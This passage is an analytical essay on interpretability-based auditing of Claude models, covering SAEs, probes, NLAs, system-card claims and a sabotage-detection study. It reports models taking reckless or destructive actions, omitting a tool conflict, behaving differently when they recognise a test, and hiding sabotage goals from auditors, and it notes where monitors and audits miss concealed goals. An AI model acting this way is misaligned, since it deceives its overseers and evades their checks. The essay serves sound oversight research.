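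After these and other negative results, Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority. It recommended linear probes as a way to monitor models with little compute and planned to work on other topics, such as comparing models before and after training. Smith and colleagues also doubted that transcoders would be a "gamechanger" any time soon. They still considered SAEs promising for exploring mysterious failures.

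The study's comparison of linear probes with SAEs was less even than it looks, because a probe needs labelled examples. An auditor can collect these for harmful requests, but not for a goal that nobody has thought of. The study is a good reason to prefer a probe for known dangers. SAEs might still suggest what to look for when the danger is unknown, although their results in *AuditBench* are not encouraging.

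### How Anthropic words its findings

Developers publish the results of such audits in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, Anthropic says it "experimented with" attribution graphs, SAE features and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations). It describes them as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. This modest description fits what the tools can do.

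In one case from that audit, researchers gave Opus an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, along with a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for "ends with 91" were already active on the original problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the features for 492 did.

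The NLA descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy and wasn't planning to deceive. The graph is good evidence for where the number came from but much weaker evidence about deception, because the argument that the model had no plan to deceive depends on not finding signs of one earlier in the text.

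Another investigation led to evidence that people could check without any interpretability tool. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the answer began, which made the researchers suspect the training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

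Claims about what a model knows are harder to check. In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its interpretability analyses "indicate" that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. Although "indicate" is suitably cautious, awareness is a strong claim. A feature for rule-breaking could be active because the model recognises what kind of situation it is in, without affecting the decision to act. To show that the feature influences the decision, the auditors would need to change the feature and see whether the model's actions change.

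Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to test such a claim about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. They took 50 random tokens from each answer by Opus 4.6 and counted the answer as showing awareness if any of the NLA descriptions referred to a test. In ordinary programming sessions, 2 of 50 answers met this criterion, and both were about designing tests. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never mentioned a test in its answers.

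The measure also fell or stayed level when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, so something inside the model seems to track the difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that this might be a response to the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested. The objection may not matter much for comparing two versions of a test, but it matters more if a system card presents the result as what the model believes.

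Transcript length also limits what an audit can cover. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Audit transcripts are often longer than this, so auditors have to choose which parts to read.

### Leads and empty searches

The best defence of these tools is that an auditor can use them without believing them. A feature or an NLA description can suggest where to look, and other methods can then confirm or refute the suggestion. The mistranslated training data is an example, because the files would be just as convincing if a lucky guess had led the auditor to them. On this view, a tool that is often wrong can still save time if its suggestions are quick to check.

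Šekrst and Geld accept this for ordinary behaviour, but they point out that the independent check is often missing where auditors need it most. Researchers can confirm a hidden goal that they planted themselves, but they have no known answer to check against when they look for deception in a production model. Šekrst and Geld exaggerate a little, because a suspected goal still makes predictions about what the model will do, and an auditor can test some of those. But if the model hides its goal well, the auditor may have few chances to observe it.

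The defence also works only when the tool finds something, because otherwise there is no lead to check. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has heard that NLAs reveal a model's "true thoughts" will take the absence of a suspicious description as clearing the model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the tool, encourages this reading with the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

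A search that finds nothing can be misleading. In an Anthropic test in which Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA's explanations showed less evaluation awareness than the model openly expressed in its answers. The 50 randomly sampled tokens often did not include the short passage in which the model wrote down its suspicion, and the explanations of even the tokens beside that passage didn't mention it. The researchers could see the mistake by reading the answers, but if the model had not written down its suspicion, they would have had only the NLA's lower figure.

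*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026), a critique on LessWrong, argues more broadly that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, though it praises the card for being thorough and honest about its limits. For instance, monitoring a model's written reasoning can't reveal reasoning that the model never writes down. The evaluators also come largely from the same family of models as Opus, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique doesn't conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

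A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that a problem is absent if the same method has found similar problems before. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on models they had trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. A person working with an automated agent identified all three of these models and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The researchers conclude that the audit would detect current Claude models if they were overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic.

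The word "overtly" is needed because a model that hides its aims might pass the same audit. The sample of three is also small, since a method that catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in 20. The test covered the whole audit, so it can't show what interpretability contributed.

### What an audit report should disclose

An audit report should state what kind of claim it makes and which version of the model the claim covers. "These features contributed to this answer" and "the model has no hidden goal" need very different evidence, but someone summarizing the report can easily substitute one for the other.

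Auditors who make a claim about many prompts should report the same details as they would for a success rate, including the number of prompts on which the tool produced nothing useful. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether the auditors found nothing even though the tool worked, or because it failed on most of the prompts. The auditors should also report the length of the prompts and, if they examined only part of a long transcript, which part and why.

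An audit report should describe the tool in enough detail to show what it could have missed. For a dictionary, those details include the layers it covers, the text it was trained on and the share of influence that comes from error nodes. For an attribution graph, they include whether the auditors explained the attention patterns or treated them as fixed. For an NLA, they include the layer and the tokens the auditors sampled.

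For each positive finding, the auditors should say what they suspected beforehand and how they confirmed the finding without the tool. If they changed features, they should report how large the changes were and what happened when they changed unrelated features by the same amount. They should also say whether a simpler method, such as talking to the model or using a linear probe, found the same thing.

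An audit that finds no hidden goal should also report how often its procedure detects hidden goals that are present. To measure this, the auditors should run the same procedure on models in which other people have planted hidden goals, including models trained to conceal them. They should also run it on harmless models to measure false alarms. The people or agents doing the auditing shouldn't know which models are which. A report might then read, with invented numbers: "We studied 200 prompts of up to 300 tokens and found no sign of a hidden goal. The same procedure found 9 of 20 planted goals and raised 1 false alarm on 20 harmless models. We did not test for goals that appear only in longer tasks."
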